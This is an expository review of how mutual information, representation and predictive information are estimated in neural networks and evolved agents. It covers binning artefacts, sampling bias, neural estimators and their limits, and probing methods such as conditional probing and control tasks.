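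In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced the tanh units with ReLU units. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so the researchers divided the range between the lowest and highest activations seen during training into 100 equal bins. The ReLU layers showed no compression, although the network still generalised well.

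They explained the difference with a model of a single hidden unit, h = tanh(wX), again using 30 equal bins. When w is small, the outputs lie near zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, nearly every output lands in one of the two outermost bins, close to −1 or +1, and the measured information falls towards 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network can appear to compress its input even though the unbinned outputs still determine X exactly.

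Two further tests support this account. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges evenly in the input to each tanh unit instead of its output, which put many more bins near −1 and +1. Most layers of the same kind of network then no longer showed compression. They also binned at the computer's full precision, and the measured information in most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training.

According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in a public review forum that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues then tried two estimators that don't use bins, one based on smoothing and one on distances between neighbouring points. Both again showed compression with tanh but not with ReLU. By 2020 the literature was split. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's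 survey table, six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. One of the mixed entries, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used bins that adjust to the activations, and found that the timing of compression varied with the initial weights.

In Geiger's example of what the estimators were detecting, a network has arranged 512 data points in four tight clusters, one for each class. If each cluster fits inside its own bin, the measured information about the input is 2 bits. If the bins are so small that every point has its own, it is 9 bits, and if one bin covers everything, it is zero. The network is the same in all three cases. A fall in the measured information during training therefore means that the points have moved closer together relative to the size of the bins.

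Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by adding a small random value to every hidden unit during both training and use. This made the information finite, and the later layers actually received the noisy signals. Moderate noise did little harm. An MNIST network made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05.

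In a noisy version of the original tanh network, Goldfeld and colleagues found that information about the input rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered, so compression can be real when the network itself is noisy. But when they constrained the weights so that few units reached their limits, compression almost vanished and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. This is only one pair of networks, but it shows that good generalisation doesn't require compression. The entropy of binned activations closely followed the clustering, so it is a reasonable measure of clustering, though a poor substitute for the exact information.

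### Networks whose states are discrete

Another approach is to build the bins into the network. Lorenzen and colleagues trained quantized networks, which round each activation to one of a fixed number of values before passing it on. They used 8 bits, or 256 values, per unit. The next layer receives only the rounded values, so the network loses the same information as the researcher. This is an important difference from binning activations only for analysis, although they acknowledge the objection that quantization just moves the binning elsewhere.

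They repeated the original task 50 times for each type of unit and computed the information from all 4,096 possible inputs, so, as in the block game, there was no sampling error. The tanh network compressed in its output layer and last hidden layer, while the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer. Each side had therefore been partly right, and the difference between tanh and ReLU could no longer be attributed to the estimator.

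Lorenzen and colleagues also reran the unquantized networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins. More bins gave higher information estimates in every case. The two phases remained visible in the tanh network, but with ReLU and 30 bins, a later layer appeared to have more information about the label than the layer it was computed from, which is impossible. Binned estimates can show this error because the later layer is computed from the exact activations, including details that binning discards. The lost detail also matters for predictive information and Φ, because two states that share a bin can lead to different bins at the next step, which can make a deterministic agent look partly random.

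The most recent exact test is *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026), which trained 375 networks on four datasets. The units in their fully connected hidden layers output only 0 or 1, much like the nodes of a Markov brain. Most experiments showed compression of at least 25% from the peak. But the rank correlation between the information a layer kept and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the dataset and network design, so compression sometimes accompanied better performance and sometimes worse. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information about the input either by shedding irrelevant details or by becoming uninformative.

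They also criticise the earlier work on quantized networks because a layer of eight units with 8 bits each has about 10¹⁹ possible states, far more than any dataset could sample adequately. This is a fair objection to the part of Lorenzen and colleagues' study that used MNIST images, if the aim is to draw conclusions about images in general. It does not affect the study's main experiment, which covered every possible input.

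Discrete states don't solve the problem for wide layers, because these have so many possible patterns that different inputs almost always produce different ones. Lorenzen and colleagues found that their more accurate MNIST networks kept nearly all the information about the input in every layer but the last, even after rounding to 8 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each unit's activations in an MNIST network into just two bins, and the value for every layer still stayed close to 13.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of test images (10,000), throughout training. In one layer, though, the values for most individual units declined. Measuring single units or small groups can reveal changes that don't show up in a whole-layer value, but it misses information that only the full layer carries.

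### Comparisons that survive a change of bins

A study should therefore report how it chose the bin edges and repeat the analysis with several bin counts. Both steps matter most when the study ranks agents. Suppose agent A records which of four servers holds a file by setting one unit to 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 or 0.75. Agent B records only whether the file is on one of the first two servers or one of the last two, by setting a unit to −0.9 or 0.9. The file is equally likely to be on any of the four servers, and the sensors show nothing about its location, so R is the information each unit carries about the server.

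| Equal-width bins between −1 and 1 | R for agent A | R for agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

A study that used only two bins would conclude that B represents the world better, when A actually stores twice as much.

Some findings stay the same when the number of bins changes. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) set one unit to random values and measured how much information reached the next. As they increased the weight of the connection, the information rose to a peak and then fell. This happened with 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins, although the height of the curve changed. They conclude that comparisons are sound as long as the bins stay fixed. That is reasonable for a single connection, but it did not hold for the two agents above.

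Fixed bins can also give different scores to two agents that behave identically. Saxe and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simple linear network. Halving the weights into a hidden unit and doubling the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The same is true of a ReLU unit if its bias is halved too. But if the unit's values were spread evenly over 16 bins, they now cover only eight, and its entropy drops from 4 bits to 3. Median splits and k-means avoid this because they adjust to each unit's range, but for the same reason they can magnify meaningless variation in a nearly constant unit.

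The scale of the activations also complicates the most useful control, an untrained network with the same design. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that information is highest at the start of training in binary networks, but starts low and rises in binned tanh networks. They suggest that small random weights keep an ordinary network's activations near zero, where they fill only a few bins, while a binary unit turns even a tiny positive or negative value into a 1 or 0. So a trained agent could score higher than its untrained control just because its activations are larger. Repeating the comparison after rescaling every unit to the same spread would show how much of the difference remains.

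## How far off are the estimates when data are limited?

After choosing the bins, a researcher has to estimate the probability of each combination of states. Marstaller and colleagues could run every case of the block game, so their frequencies were exact. For a deep network agent, the researcher usually has only a recording of limited length. The simplest approach is the plug-in estimate, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With few samples, the estimated information between variables tends to be above zero even when they are independent.

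Suppose someone tosses two fair coins together and records only two rounds. One time in four, both coins change face between rounds. Each coin predicts the other perfectly within that record, so the plug-in estimate is 1 bit. In every other case at least one coin shows the same face twice, and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. A longer record shrinks this error but never fully removes it, because the estimate can't be negative and chance patterns can only push it above zero.

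Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, attribute the problem to mutual information being a nonlinear function of the probabilities. Errors in the frequencies therefore bias the estimate even when they average to zero.

Entropy estimates err in the other direction. A short record misses rare states, which makes a variable look more predictable than it is. Hintze and Adami use a standard approximation for this shortfall: (M − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for M possible states and N samples. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the joint entropy H(X,Y) has the largest shortfall because it has the most states. It enters with a minus sign, so the estimate comes out too high. For independent variables with Kx and Ky states, the three shortfalls combine to

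bias ≈ (Kx − 1)(Ky − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

### How 600 samples can produce a bit of false information

For two unrelated variables with 15 states each and 600 samples, the formula gives a bias of 14 × 14/(2 × 600 × 0.693) ≈ 0.24 bits. Conditioning on a third variable increases the bias, because each of its states needs a separate estimate. If the third variable has six equally common states, each estimate uses about 100 samples, and the bias rises to about 1.4 bits. These numbers are realistic, since Ingel and colleagues sorted their LSTM agent's memory into 15 bins, distinguished six states of the world and recorded 600 time steps at a time.

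The formula is outside its valid range here because it assumes several samples for every combination of states, and 100 samples have to cover 225 combinations. With only ten samples, it would give a bias of 14 bits, although two 15-state variables cannot share more than 3.9 bits. The bias also depends on how many states the variables actually use. If both used only three of their 15 bins, the formula would give about 0.03 bits for 100 samples instead of 1.4. To find the actual bias, a researcher has to simulate unrelated data with similar frequencies or shuffle the real data.

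The error can even change sign. If one 15-state variable is an exact copy of the other, only 15 of the 225 combinations ever occur, so all three entropy estimates are too low by the same amount. The mutual information estimate is then too low by about 0.02 bits. The correction needed is therefore almost zero for a tight relationship but may be large for a loose one, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which applies.

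### More patterns than samples

The problem grows quickly with the number of units. Twenty binary nodes have about a million possible patterns and up to 20 bits of entropy. A record of 60,000 samples contains at most 60,000 different patterns, so its plug-in entropy cannot exceed log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits. If the nodes were independent and equally likely to be on or off, the estimate would be more than four bits too low.

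Estimates of mutual information can be just as misleading. Suppose a researcher tosses those 20 coins once for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images. About 94% of the images get a pattern that no other image has. In this dataset, such a pattern identifies the image and therefore the digit. The plug-in estimate of the mutual information between pattern and digit would be about 3.27 bits, out of a possible 3.32, even though the true value is zero.

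Hintze and Adami's digit network had 20 hidden units, so they knew that 60,000 images could not cover all the possible patterns, but they expected the error to be small. A network that sorts images into ten classes needs to pass on only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so training should reduce its hidden states to about ten patterns. The binned hidden layer had a measured entropy of 3.319 bits, about what ten equally common patterns would have. K-means clustering of the unbinned activations also pointed to about ten groups. With only ten patterns, the entropy estimate would be about 0.0001 bits too low.

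This is a reasonable argument for a trained classifier, and 3.3 bits is so far below the 15.9-bit ceiling that undersampling is unlikely to explain it. But the argument may not apply to other networks. The bias depends on all the patterns that can occur, including rare ones, and a layer with low entropy can still have thousands of rare patterns. Goldfeld and colleagues found close to the maximum measurable information in every layer of a different MNIST network, even with two bins per unit. An untrained network, or an agent in an open-ended world, also hasn't learned to group its states into ten classes.

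### Corrections and shuffled controls

The most direct remedy is to subtract the bias that the formula predicts. This works if there are several samples per combination and the researcher knows how many combinations can occur.

The bias can also be measured from the data. When the formula holds, the bias is proportional to 1/N, so halving the data doubles it. For the two unrelated 15-state variables, all 600 samples give about 0.24 bits and each half gives about 0.47. A straight line through these values reaches zero at 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinite data. Abdelaleem and colleagues turn this into a test. They split the data into one to ten equal parts, plot the estimates against the number of parts, and drop the smallest parts if the curve bends too much. If they have to cut back to five parts or fewer, they declare the estimate unreliable. This check is useful because most estimators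 return a number even when the data cannot support one.

*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives confidence intervals for variables with finitely many states, without assumptions about the distribution or the sample size. The intervals combine a bound on how far the observed frequencies are likely to differ from the true ones with a bound on how much that difference could change the mutual information. Bounds that hold for every distribution are usually conservative, so the intervals are probably wide when there are more possible combinations of states than samples.

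A shuffled control keeps the values of both variables but pairs them at random. The researcher recomputes the information for many shuffles, and any information that remains is bias. If the real data give 0.30 bits and the shuffled data give between 0.20 and 0.27, there is probably some real information. For R, the researcher has to shuffle within each sensor state, because shuffling across states would also break the sensors' links with the memory and the world.

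Shuffling needs no formula and accounts for unevenly filled bins. However, it measures the bias for unrelated variables, which may differ from the bias in the real data. When one 15-state variable is an exact copy of the other, the plug-in estimate is 3.89 bits, very close to the true 3.91. The shuffled data would still give about 0.24 bits, and subtracting that would lower the estimate to 3.65. A shuffled control is therefore better for testing whether the variables share any information than for correcting the estimate of how much they share.

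### Estimators that work without bins

Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between samples. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each sample, it finds the distance to the closest neighbours in X and Y together, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in X alone and in Y alone. If X and Y are related, samples that are close in X tend to be close in Y too, so the distance is short and the counts are low, which gives a high estimate.

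KSG assumes that the probability density barely changes within each neighbourhood. This is plausible for a few variables, but in many dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away. Abdelaleem and colleagues give a rough rule that the number of samples must be well above (A/a)^K, where A is the range of each variable, a is the size of the distribution's finest detail and K is the total number of dimensions. Even if A is only twice a, this means more than a million samples for 20 dimensions and more than a trillion for 40.

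Gaussian formulas assume that the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. For two variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), or about 1.2 bits when ρ = 0.9. For two layers, the method finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each layer, that correlate as strongly as possible, then applies the formula to each pair and adds the results. This is fast, and it is accurate when the assumption holds.

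When it doesn't hold, the estimate can be too low or too high. A unit that responds equally to obstacles at the same distance to the left and to the right can carry a lot of information about where the obstacle is, yet have zero correlation with its position. But in a nonlinear test with 500 dimensions on each side, Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the estimate kept rising as they included more pairs. The formula also fails if a layer has more units than samples, because some weighted sum of the units then fits any target perfectly, which gives a correlation of 1 and an infinite estimate.

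*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) points out that numerical precision also limits the estimates. When the correlation ρ is close to 1, a tiny error in it changes the information a great deal. Computers often store numbers with an error of about one part in a million, and a correlation that close to 1 corresponds to about 9.5 bits. Estimates for a single pair of variables are unreliable around that level, even if the distribution is exactly normal.

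### Neural estimators and their ceilings

Neural estimators train a separate network, the critic, to tell real pairs of X and Y from mismatched ones. The critic gives each pair a score T(x,y). MINE (mutual information neural estimation) adjusts the critic to maximise

average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs).

With exact averages, this quantity never exceeds the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information with the best possible critic. In practice the averages are estimated from samples, and because of the exponential, a few rare mismatched pairs with high scores can dominate the second average. The estimate is too high if the sample misses these pairs, and it can be very different if the sample includes them.

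InfoNCE, a method that also serves to train networks, is more stable. It takes a batch of B real pairs, and the critic has to pick out each x's true partner from the B values of y. The estimate is the average, over the batch, of

log₂ [e^T(true pair) / average of e^T over all B candidates].

The true pair is one of the B candidates, so the ratio can't exceed B and the estimate can't exceed log₂ B. A batch of 128 limits the estimate to 7 bits, and reaching 20 bits would take a batch of more than a million. This limit doesn't matter when measuring the two bits about which of four servers holds a file, but it can be a serious problem when measuring the predictive information of a whole layer. An estimate near the limit may show only that the true value is at least that high.

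In *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019) applied such estimators to recurrent networks with 32 hidden units, including LSTMs. They added noise to the hidden state to make the information finite, and used a simulated oscillator for which they could calculate the best achievable values. When they trained the critic for too long on limited data, it memorised the training pairs and the estimates became too high. They therefore used one set of held-out data to decide when to stop training and another to compute the final estimate. The estimates agreed with the known value for the best possible encoder.

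Abdelaleem and colleagues also stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but they report the estimate from the training data at that point. They argue that the held-out estimate is usually too low, and in their tests the training estimate was closer to the truth. Their procedure may therefore be better for judging how much information a network contains. The procedure of Dong and colleagues is safer for claiming that a network contains some information, because a held-out InfoNCE estimate is on average a valid lower bound.

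R is the information that memory and sensors together carry about the world, I(E;M,S), minus the information that the sensors carry alone, I(E;S). A critic can estimate a lower bound on each term, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. If the critic underestimates I(E;S) by more than it underestimates I(E;M,S), the estimate of R is too high.

Without assumptions about the data, no estimator can guarantee from a limited sample that the mutual information is large. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves this for any procedure whose result is at or below the true value at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Given N ≥ 50 independent samples, the result will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96% (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 60,000 samples the limit is about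 39 bits, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take around 90 trillion samples.

A bag of numbered tickets illustrates the proof's reasoning. Someone who draws 1,000 tickets without seeing a repeated number can't tell whether the bag holds a billion different numbers or vastly more. A procedure that must not overstate the entropy of the smaller bag therefore cannot give the much higher entropy of the larger one. For discrete variables, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed lower bound on it has the same limit. The proof extends to continuous variables because one can always divide them into bins.

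The theorem limits guarantees rather than estimates. It matters little for R when the world variable is a single fact worth a few bits, but more for whole-layer predictive information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that MINE is accurate with a moderate number of samples. As an alternative to MINE, they suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This can produce large estimates from a realistic amount of data, but they are neither upper nor lower bounds.

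### Tests with known answers

Estimators can be tested on data whose true mutual information is known. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) describes how to build such tests from real data by drawing two correlated binary labels and replacing each with a random example that has that label, such as an image of a 0 or a 1. If each image identifies its label, the two images share exactly as much information as the labels do. Over 200 test sets per data source, with true values from 0 to 1 bit, estimators in the same family as MINE and InfoNCE had high variance.

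Abdelaleem and colleagues tested larger amounts of information, using two sets of ten hidden variables that shared 4 bits. They passed each set through a random network with 500 outputs. With their procedure, InfoNCE recovered almost exactly 4 bits from only 256 samples, while KSG did not converge on the right value. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden variables, the estimate captured only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden variables, it stayed far too low.

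The accuracy of the estimates seems to depend mostly on how many dimensions X and Y share, not on how many units the researcher records. That is encouraging for measuring R when the world variable has only a few values, but less so for measuring predictive information between two states of a wide layer, which may share hundreds of dimensions.

When the true information was 8 bits, InfoNCE stayed near its ceiling of 7 bits. SMILE, a version of MINE that limits extreme scores, increasingly overestimated the information as the sample grew. On pairs of distorted MNIST images that shared only their digit, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, compared with a true value of about 3.3 bits.

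Foresti and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison and found that no method performed best in every case. The table shows the size of each method's errors when paired images shared only their class, one of ten, so the true value was 2.3 nats (3.3 bits). WKL is another nearest-neighbour method, and the two versions of MINDE use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the estimators used embeddings, which are the internal activations of a trained image network.

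| Estimator | MNIST pixels (784 numbers) | CIFAR-10 embeddings (16 numbers) | CIFAR-10 embeddings (512 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 nats | Too slow |
| WKL | Too slow | 2.30 nats | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 nats | 0.01 nats | 0.02 nats |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 nats | 0.03 nats |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 nats | 0.12 nats | Numerically unstable |
| MINDE-J | Numerically unstable | 6.50 nats | Numerically unstable |

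On the 16-number embeddings, KSG was essentially exact, while WKL missed all of the information and MINDE-J was off by nearly three times the true value. MINE and InfoNCE did very well on the 512-number embeddings, which are the closest to an agent's activations. But the image network had probably already separated the classes, which makes the task easier than finding information that a network encodes in a tangled form. MINE did much worse when the shared quantity was the brightness of MNIST images and the true value was 5 nats. Its error was 2.30 nats, compared with 0.93 for MINDE-C.

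Even methods designed for large amounts of information are sensitive to how the variables are distributed. For two normally distributed 64-dimensional variables sharing 128 nats of information, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats. When Foresti and colleagues transformed the same variables to have uniform distributions, which leaves the true information unchanged, it estimated only about 50.

*InfoBridge* (2025) presents a newer method that also performed well at high values. In tests with 20 to 160 dimensions, true values from 10 to 80 and 100,000 training samples, its estimates were the most accurate, while MINE and InfoNCE failed to capture the high values. The method's developers ran these tests, and Foresti and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

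Foresti and colleagues argue that for any estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the information. If Y has n equally likely states and X determines Y, they share log₂ n bits, and it takes at least n samples just to see every state. For 20 bits, that is about a million samples.

Estimator rankings change so much from one test to another that it helps to build a test from the data of the agent being studied. A researcher could add a signal carrying a known number of bits to recorded activations, then check whether the estimator recovers that number from as many samples as the study has.

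### Correlated time steps and trends that are only bias

The formulas and limits above assume independent samples, but consecutive time steps from an agent are often nearly identical. Suppose a memory unit and an unrelated feature of the world each have four states, and both take new random values every ten steps. A recording of 600 steps then contains only 60 independent observations. The bias is about 0.11 bits, whereas the formula with N = 600 gives 0.01.

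An ordinary shuffled control would hide this. It pairs individual time steps at random, so the shuffled data behave like 600 independent samples and give about 0.01 bits, which makes the 0.11 bits from the real data look like a clear finding. Splitting the data at random also fails, because a random half of the steps still includes nearly all of the 60 stretches. The estimate therefore barely changes and appears unbiased. For a neural estimator, a random split puts almost identical steps in the training and test sets, so memorised pairs can raise even the held-out estimate.

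Working with whole episodes is safer. The researcher can pair the memory from one episode with the world from another as a control, and keep each episode together when splitting the data. But if all episodes begin in the same way, the fifth step of one resembles the fifth step of the next, so the control retains any information that the memory and the world share only because both depend on the time since the start. If the agent and its world are also deterministic, every episode is identical, and recording more of them adds no information.

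The bias can also change during training. Suppose two unrelated units each occupy three of their 15 bins early on, while their activations are small, and all 15 later. With 600 independent samples, the estimated information between them rises from about 0.005 bits to 0.24, although they never share any. If training instead gathers the hidden states into a few patterns, as it did in Hintze and Adami's network, the bias can fall, which could look as if the network were discarding information.

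Changes in an agent's behaviour also affect the bias. If the researcher records a fixed number of episodes, an agent that learns to survive longer produces more time steps, which lowers the bias. The bias rises if the agent learns to stay still, because the same number of steps then contains fewer independent observations.

A study that follows a measure through training should therefore compute an episode-shuffled control at every checkpoint, using the same amount of data, and plot it beside the measured value. If both curves rise by a similar amount, the trend is probably bias. If the control stays flat while the measured value rises, a change in the number of occupied bins is unlikely to be the cause.

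## How can representation and predictive information be measured in large networks?

Calculating R requires the probability of every joint state of an agent's memory, and no recording of a layer with hundreds of units is long enough to estimate these probabilities. Researchers have tried measuring a few nodes at a time, or keeping the whole layer but counting only the information a simple predictor can extract from it. Predictive information can be approximated in similar ways.

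### Information smeared over many nodes

In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) measured R for each node in Markov brains, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks, all with ten hidden nodes. They evolved 400 populations of each kind on a version of the block game and analysed the agents that made no mistakes from any of the 64 starting conditions (154 Markov brains, 64 LSTMs and 130 recurrent networks). For each agent they made a table of R values, with a row for each of three facts about the block (its size, side and direction) and a column for each node.

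In the Markov brains, a few cells held most of the information. In the LSTMs, and even more in the recurrent networks, many nodes carried a little information about every fact. Hintze and colleagues call this smearing. They measure it for each node by taking every pair of facts and adding up the smaller amount of information from each pair. If a node carries 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location, the three pairs contribute 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, so the node's smearing is 0.7 bits. A node that carries information about only one fact has zero smearing. The designs probably differ because a gate in a Markov brain connects to only a few nodes, while in the other two designs nearly all the nodes are connected to each other.

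Smearing makes the values for single nodes hard to interpret, because they don't add up to the R of the whole memory. If ten nodes hold identical copies of one bit, their values sum to ten bits. The sum can also be far too low. Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov brains to repeat a stream of input bits after various delays. In one brain, an output depended on whether two memory nodes had the same value. Each node alone carried zero bits about that output, but together they determined it completely.

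The obvious remedy is to test groups of nodes. Bohm and colleagues look for the smallest group that predicts a given feature, starting with single nodes, and call the size of that group the feature's fragmentation. A computer can quickly check the 255 possible groups of eight memory nodes, but a hundred nodes form about 10³⁰ groups, which is too many to test.

### Searching for the nodes that matter

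Hintze and Adami found a way to shorten the search in their digit network, which has 20 hidden nodes. They ask which of these nodes pass information about the digit on to the network's answer. They split the hidden layer into a candidate set Y_R and a remainder Y_0, and define the relay information of the candidates as

I_R = I(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0),

where X_in is the correct digit and X_out is the network's answer. This is the information that the digit, the answer and the candidate nodes all share, once the states of the remaining nodes are known. Their algorithm then removes nodes one at a time:

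1. Put all 20 nodes in Y_R.
2. For each node in Y_R, work out how much relay information the others would have without it.
3. Move the node that costs the least information to Y_0 permanently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one node is left.

The algorithm takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 calculations, compared with about a million for an exhaustive search. On a desktop computer, it took about 30 seconds for all ten digits, while the exhaustive search took about 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9% of all subsets carried more information than the ones the algorithm chose.

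Hintze and Adami tested whether the method finds the right nodes by building a control network whose relays they knew. They trained ten small networks, one for each digit, with two hidden nodes each, and joined them into a composite network with 20 hidden nodes. The algorithm identified the correct pair for each digit, apart from some noise. In the ordinary network, which learned all ten digits at once, information about each digit was spread haphazardly over the nodes, and many nodes were redundant. This network was trained by gradient descent, so smearing is not limited to evolved networks.

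They also set the activations of groups of nodes to zero and measured how much accuracy the network lost. Relay information explained more than 75% of the variance in this loss for the composite network and more than 45% for the ordinary one. This is better evidence than a correlation with fitness because it links the measure to what the nodes do. But the difference between the two networks suggests that the measure works best in networks with a tidy structure, which large networks probably lack.

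Hintze and Adami conjecture that their algorithm would take about 24 hours on a network of 1,000 nodes. This estimate is based only on the number of calculations, and conditioning on Y_0 causes a more serious problem. If two nodes hold identical copies of a bit, moving either into Y_0 reduces the relay information of the other to zero, even though either could relay the bit alone. Limited data have the same effect in a wide layer. If the nodes vary independently, the first 20 or so in Y_0 can identify most of the training images, and therefore their digits, so the other 980 would seem to relay almost nothing.

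### Counting only what a simple predictor can use

Instead of searching for the right nodes, a researcher can train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact about the world from a layer's activations. The theory behind this comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start by choosing a class of predictors V, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about E that remains for this class is the average surprise of its best member:

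H_V(E|M) = lowest average of −log₂ f(e|m) over all predictors f in V.

The usable information from M to E is I_V(M→E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E|M), where H_V(E) is the average surprise of the best predictor that ignores M. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message shares as much information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader with limited computing power, the encrypted message contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. Ordinary mutual information can never increase in this way. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that usable information also depends on direction, since predicting E from M can be easy when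 predicting M from E is hard.

Restricting the class of predictors also helps with estimation. For classes that are not too complex, such as linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it. Estimators of ordinary mutual information have no comparable guarantee. However, the result depends on both the activations and the chosen class, so a different class can give a different number.

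R also subtracts what the sensors show. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, do the same for usable information. They train one probe on a baseline input alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, and subtract the first probe's performance from the second's. If the sensors are the baseline, this estimates

I_V(M→E|S) = H_V(E|S) − H_V(E|S,M),

which has exactly the form of R = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M).

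The two can differ even when the whole context counts as the sensors, which forces R to zero. Suppose a file is on either the Berlin server or the Madrid server. One line of an agent's context gives the file's location last week, and another records whether anyone has since moved it to the other server. All four combinations are equally likely, so the file's current location can be worked out from both lines together but not predicted from either alone. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, which can't capture how the two lines interact, so it does no better than chance and its remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model has computed the current location, and one of its activations is high for Berlin and low for Madrid, a linear probe that also receives the activations makes no mistakes. The gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, although R is zero.

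An untrained network can also produce such a gain. Its random, nonlinear units mix their inputs in many different ways, and in a wide layer some weighted sum of their outputs will often separate Berlin from Madrid. Researchers should therefore run the same pair of probes on an untrained network of the same design to see how much of the gain comes from training.

The second probe receives both inputs because the more common method, which trains one probe on the activations alone and another on the baseline alone, can underestimate what the activations add. Suppose the sensors provide 0.8 bits of a one-bit fact and the memory stores only the missing 0.2 bits. Subtracting the separate results gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits. Conditional probing gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 bits, which is the amount the memory adds.

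Hewitt and colleagues show that conditional probing changes a result about ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs. They used linear probes to predict each word's part of speech, with the word's context-free vector as the baseline. With separate probes, the advantage over the baseline fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Conditional probing also showed that the transformer RoBERTa retains part-of-speech information not available from the word alone into deeper layers than separate probes had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same pattern.

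Conditional probing is probably the most practical substitute for R in a large network. It needs no bins, works with thousands of units, and, like R, counts only the information in memory that the sensors don't already provide. As with neural estimates of R, the gain looks larger than it is if the baseline probe is poorly trained.

### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe might compute the answer itself. In the server example, a probe with a hidden layer could learn to combine the two lines, so its success would not show that the model had combined them. Conditional probing guards against this if the baseline contains both lines, because the probe can then succeed using the baseline alone. It helps less when the baseline contains only the latest observation and the activations still contain raw traces of earlier ones.

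A probe that labels words by part of speech might memorise which label goes with which word. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a probe learns to answer "verb" whenever it sees the vector for "walk". *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes testing for this with a control task, in which the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the dataset accordingly and trains the same kind of probe on it. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only five points, so memorisation could explain most of its success.

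On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy, which supports keeping probes simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the answer to the worry about overly capable probes.

A control task isolates the probe's own contribution only if the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels. Activations usually identify the word, so a probe can memorize the label assigned to each one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting a language model reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

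A control task should reproduce whatever shortcut the probe might take, which for agents is often based on time rather than vocabulary. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar case. Its probes predict from a hidden state in a model's written reasoning whether patching that state (copying it into another run) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a state is.

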